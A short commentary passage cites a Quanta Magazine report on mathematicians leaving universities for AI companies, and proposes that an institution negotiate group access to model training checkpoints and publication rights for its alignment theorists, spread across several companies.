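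Quanta Magazine reports that some mathematicians are moving from universities to OpenAI, Google and start-ups such as Harmonic and Axiom Math. Moving solves the problem of access for them, but a host that wants to keep its alignment theorists could negotiate access for them as a group. It could ask a company for copies of one model saved throughout its training and a written right to publish critical findings. The company could still refuse to renew the agreement after an unwelcome result, so the host would do better to have agreements with more than one company.
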